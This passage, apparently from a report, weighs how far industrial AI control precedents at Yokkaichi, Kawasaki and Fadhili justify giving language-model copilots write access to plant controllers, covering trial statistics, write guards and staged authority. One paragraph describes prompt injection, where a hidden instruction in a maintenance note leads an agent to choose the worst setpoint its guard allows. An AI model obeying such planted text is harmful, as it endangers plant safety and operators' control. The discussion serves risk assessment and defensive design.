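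JSR's rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022, and the new owner formally adopted the AI in March 2023, after almost a year of use. The AI is now a routine part of operations. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it ran without problems while outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control to hold the column's liquid level.

Yokogawa's 2023 announcement states that the same AI model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but the company's later interview article describes a new version that started in April 2022, after such a shutdown. If the AI needed revision, other owners should expect to repeat part of the trial after major maintenance.

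ENEOS Corporation has a separate project with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks at its Kawasaki refinery. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) describes a two-day trial on a butadiene unit. After repeated tests, the AI began running that unit continuously in January 2023, adjusting nine valves at once (Preferred Networks, 2023). A year later, ENEOS extended the method to a crude oil unit with 13 valves and 930 sensors, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024). The companies claim better stability and efficiency than manual operation but give no percentages.

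Even long trials can't rule out rare failures. If serious failures occur at random at a rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3. Running for 35 days without a serious failure therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that such failures happen less than about once in 12 days. A year without one shows that there are fewer than about three a year. To show that there is fewer than one in ten years, the plant would need a 30-year trial without a failure. The owners could accept the AI after much shorter trials because interlocks and safety systems remained in place to deal with rare failures.

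### How far the precedents apply to language models

The AI at Yokkaichi received a fixed set of readings and returned two valve positions, so engineers could replay past months and see exactly what it would have done. A language-model agent also reads free text, including notes that anyone on site may have written, and it chooses which functions to call and in what order. One connector for Siemens' TIA Portal offers 230 actions, which allows

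230⁵ ≈ 640 billion

different sequences of five calls, before counting the values in each call. An agent may also get a different task with every request. Thirty-five good days of adjusting thick batches would reveal little about how it handles a stuck steam valve.

A write guard can limit what an agent can do, much as the design of these older systems limited them. If the tank's controller accepts only one setpoint from the copilot, between 65 and 75 °C and in small steps, the agent can affect the process no more than APC could with the same limits, no matter how many sequences of calls it might try. Joo and Kim's guard on the air-handling plant worked this way, with one setpoint per run.

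The guard handles outputs well but does nothing about inputs. A hidden instruction in a maintenance note could lead the agent to pick the worst value the guard allows, a risk APC avoids because it reads only numbers. The owner of an agent should therefore assume that it will sometimes choose values at the limit of its allowed range. Trial evidence also applies only to the model version tested. The Yokkaichi team keeps its proven AI model available while it builds a new one, but a cloud vendor may replace a language model without letting the plant keep the old one.

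Limiting an agent to a narrow task also removes much of the reason for using one. Advanced process control (APC) can already manage a single setpoint, and Rosenthal's simulations suggest that a language model helps most when a plant has to reach new targets in unusual conditions.

Google, JSR and ENEOS let software choose values for equipment but not rewrite control programs, so their experience does not support letting a copilot download logic to a controller.

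### Pressures in 2025 and 2026

The evidence of pressure to give software more authority consists mostly of statements by owners and vendors. Yokogawa surveyed 534 decision makers in 2021, and 42 per cent expected AI for process optimisation to have a significant impact on plant autonomy within three years. The survey measured only expectations, and that three-year period has since ended.

Staffing is the reason plant owners give most directly. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* explains that the company is developing the technology as the number of experienced operators falls. ENEOS Materials likewise cited retirements when it adopted Yokogawa's AI. Fujitsu (2026) blamed Japan's low birth rate for labour shortages when it announced plans in July to explore AI-controlled machinery with three robot makers. Fujitsu hopes to sell such systems, so the statement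 from ENEOS, a refinery owner, carries more weight. All three companies are Japanese, and the pressure may be weaker in countries with younger workforces.

A plant that lacks experts may not need to give a copilot write access, because a read-only copilot can explain what a retired engineer knew. Olyniec (2026), in *Leveraging AI To Close Knowledge Gaps*, reports that plant teams think AI's real value depends on capturing knowledge and keeping data secure. Write access addresses a different problem, a shortage of people on shift to carry out the copilot's advice.

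Google's operators had this second problem, and vendors now advertise a shorter path from data to action. In November, Schneider Electric (2026) announced, with Amazon's cloud business, an architecture that connects operational data with factory-floor control while keeping time-critical processing on site. Emerson promotes its Ovation agents as a way for operators to resolve issues faster. Neither claim includes a measurement of how much time plants lose between advice and action. The Yokkaichi staff give a more specific reason for direct control, that the AI can operate two valves at the same time and a person can't. That advantage disappears on a slow process with one setpoint, such as the heated tank.

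Competition is pushing some vendors towards software that acts. In a release under its 2026 slogan "Industrial AI that acts, not just advises", Siemens contrasts its Eigen agent with assistants that only "generate suggestions". It claims Eigen works two to five times faster than manual workflows and improves solution quality by 80 per cent. Siemens' *The new AI agent doesn't just make suggestions* (2026), a release from its Hungarian branch, attributes these figures to pilot tests at more than 100 companies. Neither release explains how Siemens measured quality. Eigen acts in engineering projects.

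Emerson uses the limits on its AI's authority as a selling point. Its *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* says that AI "does not control the process directly". But *Control* reports that Emerson counts advanced process control (APC) among its uses of AI, and APC writes setpoints. Emerson's statement makes sense only for the newer assistants. Even for those, the limit may not last, since Emerson's DeltaV vice president believes that some on-site AI is mature enough for process control and could help configure control strategies.

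Customers can also go beyond advisory-only use without waiting for a vendor. Independent connectors already let general-purpose models edit TIA Portal projects or write device parameters on WAGO controllers. Inductive Automation's survey of early users of its MCP module suggests that most of this demand is for engineering work. A vendor may reasonably argue that a supported write function with limits is safer than a connector an engineer found online. The same argument could justify almost any function that customers can build themselves, so a plant should still ask whether it needs the function.

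Better models add to the pressure because they weaken the objection that copilots invent things. In Joo and Kim's runs, one model produced unsupported claims much less often than the other. Owners who see such a difference will find it harder to defend a limit based on the weaker model. But even the better model produced too many unsupported claims for its reports to go unchecked.

### How authority grows

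Yokogawa's AI went from simulation to a standard product in eight years:

| Date | Setting | What the AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Simulated chemical plant | Nothing outside the simulation |
| 2019 | Training rig with three water tanks | Control the water level |
| 2020 | Simulator of an entire plant | Nothing outside the simulation |
| Before the 2022 trial | JSR's distillation column | Propose values that operators entered |
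| January–February 2022 | The same column | Set two valves for 35 days |
| April 2022–March 2023 | The same column | Set the valves continuously, until formal adoption |
| October 2025 | Aramco's Fadhili gas plant | Control the core of a gas-treatment unit |
| November 2026 | Yokogawa's CENTUM control system | Run as a standard function |

At Fadhili, in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated AI agents control a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. They use reinforcement learning and are not language models. Yokogawa (2025) describes three phases, each covering more of the unit, and reports initial reductions of 10 to 15 per cent in the use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases. Aramco was still evaluating the system when Yokogawa published these figures.

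The AI has also moved closer to the equipment. PTQ describes a separate AI station at about level 3 of the plant's network that exchanges data with the control system. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that the AI runs inside the controller in the version Yokogawa (2026) put on sale on 19 November. Operators monitor it from their usual screens, as they would any other control loop. A plant can no longer disconnect such an AI by cutting a network link, so the switch back to ordinary control has to work within the controller.

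At Google and Yokkaichi, operators first accepted or entered each value, and later approved an AI model and its limits. The Yokkaichi model keeps the liquid level within 5 per cent of its target, and the team would like to reduce this to 2 per cent. This range limits the result, while a write guard limits the commands sent to the plant. A plant needs both limits, because a copilot can keep a tank's setpoint within its permitted band while the temperature drifts out of range.

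A language-model copilot could take the same route, starting with an offline project, then moving to an emulator or test rig, and finally to the live tank with approval for every change. The offline step is already under way. Automation World's *Using AI In Large-Scale Control System Migrations* (2026) describes AI doing repetitive work when plants replace old control systems, with engineers still responsible for validation.

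Before pre-approving half-degree changes to the tank's setpoint, the plant could require a run of harmless proposals. By the same reasoning as for the trials, 300 in a row would show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent are harmful. At 36 small proposals per shift, that takes just over eight shifts. Showing a rate below 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 proposals, or about 83 shifts. An engineer has to judge each proposal by its likely or actual effect, because operators accept too much wrong advice for their acceptance to show that a proposal is harmless. The count should start again when the vendor changes the model. Success with the tank's setpoint would not justify skipping the trial for a second setpoint, let alone a whole unit.

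Owners don't always grant software as much authority as it could use. ExxonMobil, for example, keeps its oil-field copilot advisory-only, although the copilot can plan and call tools. The accounts from Google, Yokogawa and Preferred Networks describe only extensions of authority. None reports an owner permanently withdrawing it, but companies have little reason to publicize switching off an AI.

These accounts also don't specify what would make an owner permanently withdraw the software's authority. Google's automatic switch to a neutral state covers the first minutes after a violation. Before the trial begins, a plant could add a longer-term rule, such as returning the copilot to advisory-only mode after two violations in a month until an engineer has explained both. Managers who wait until after a failure to set such a rule will already have budgeted for the savings, which could make them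 reluctant to restrict the copilot.
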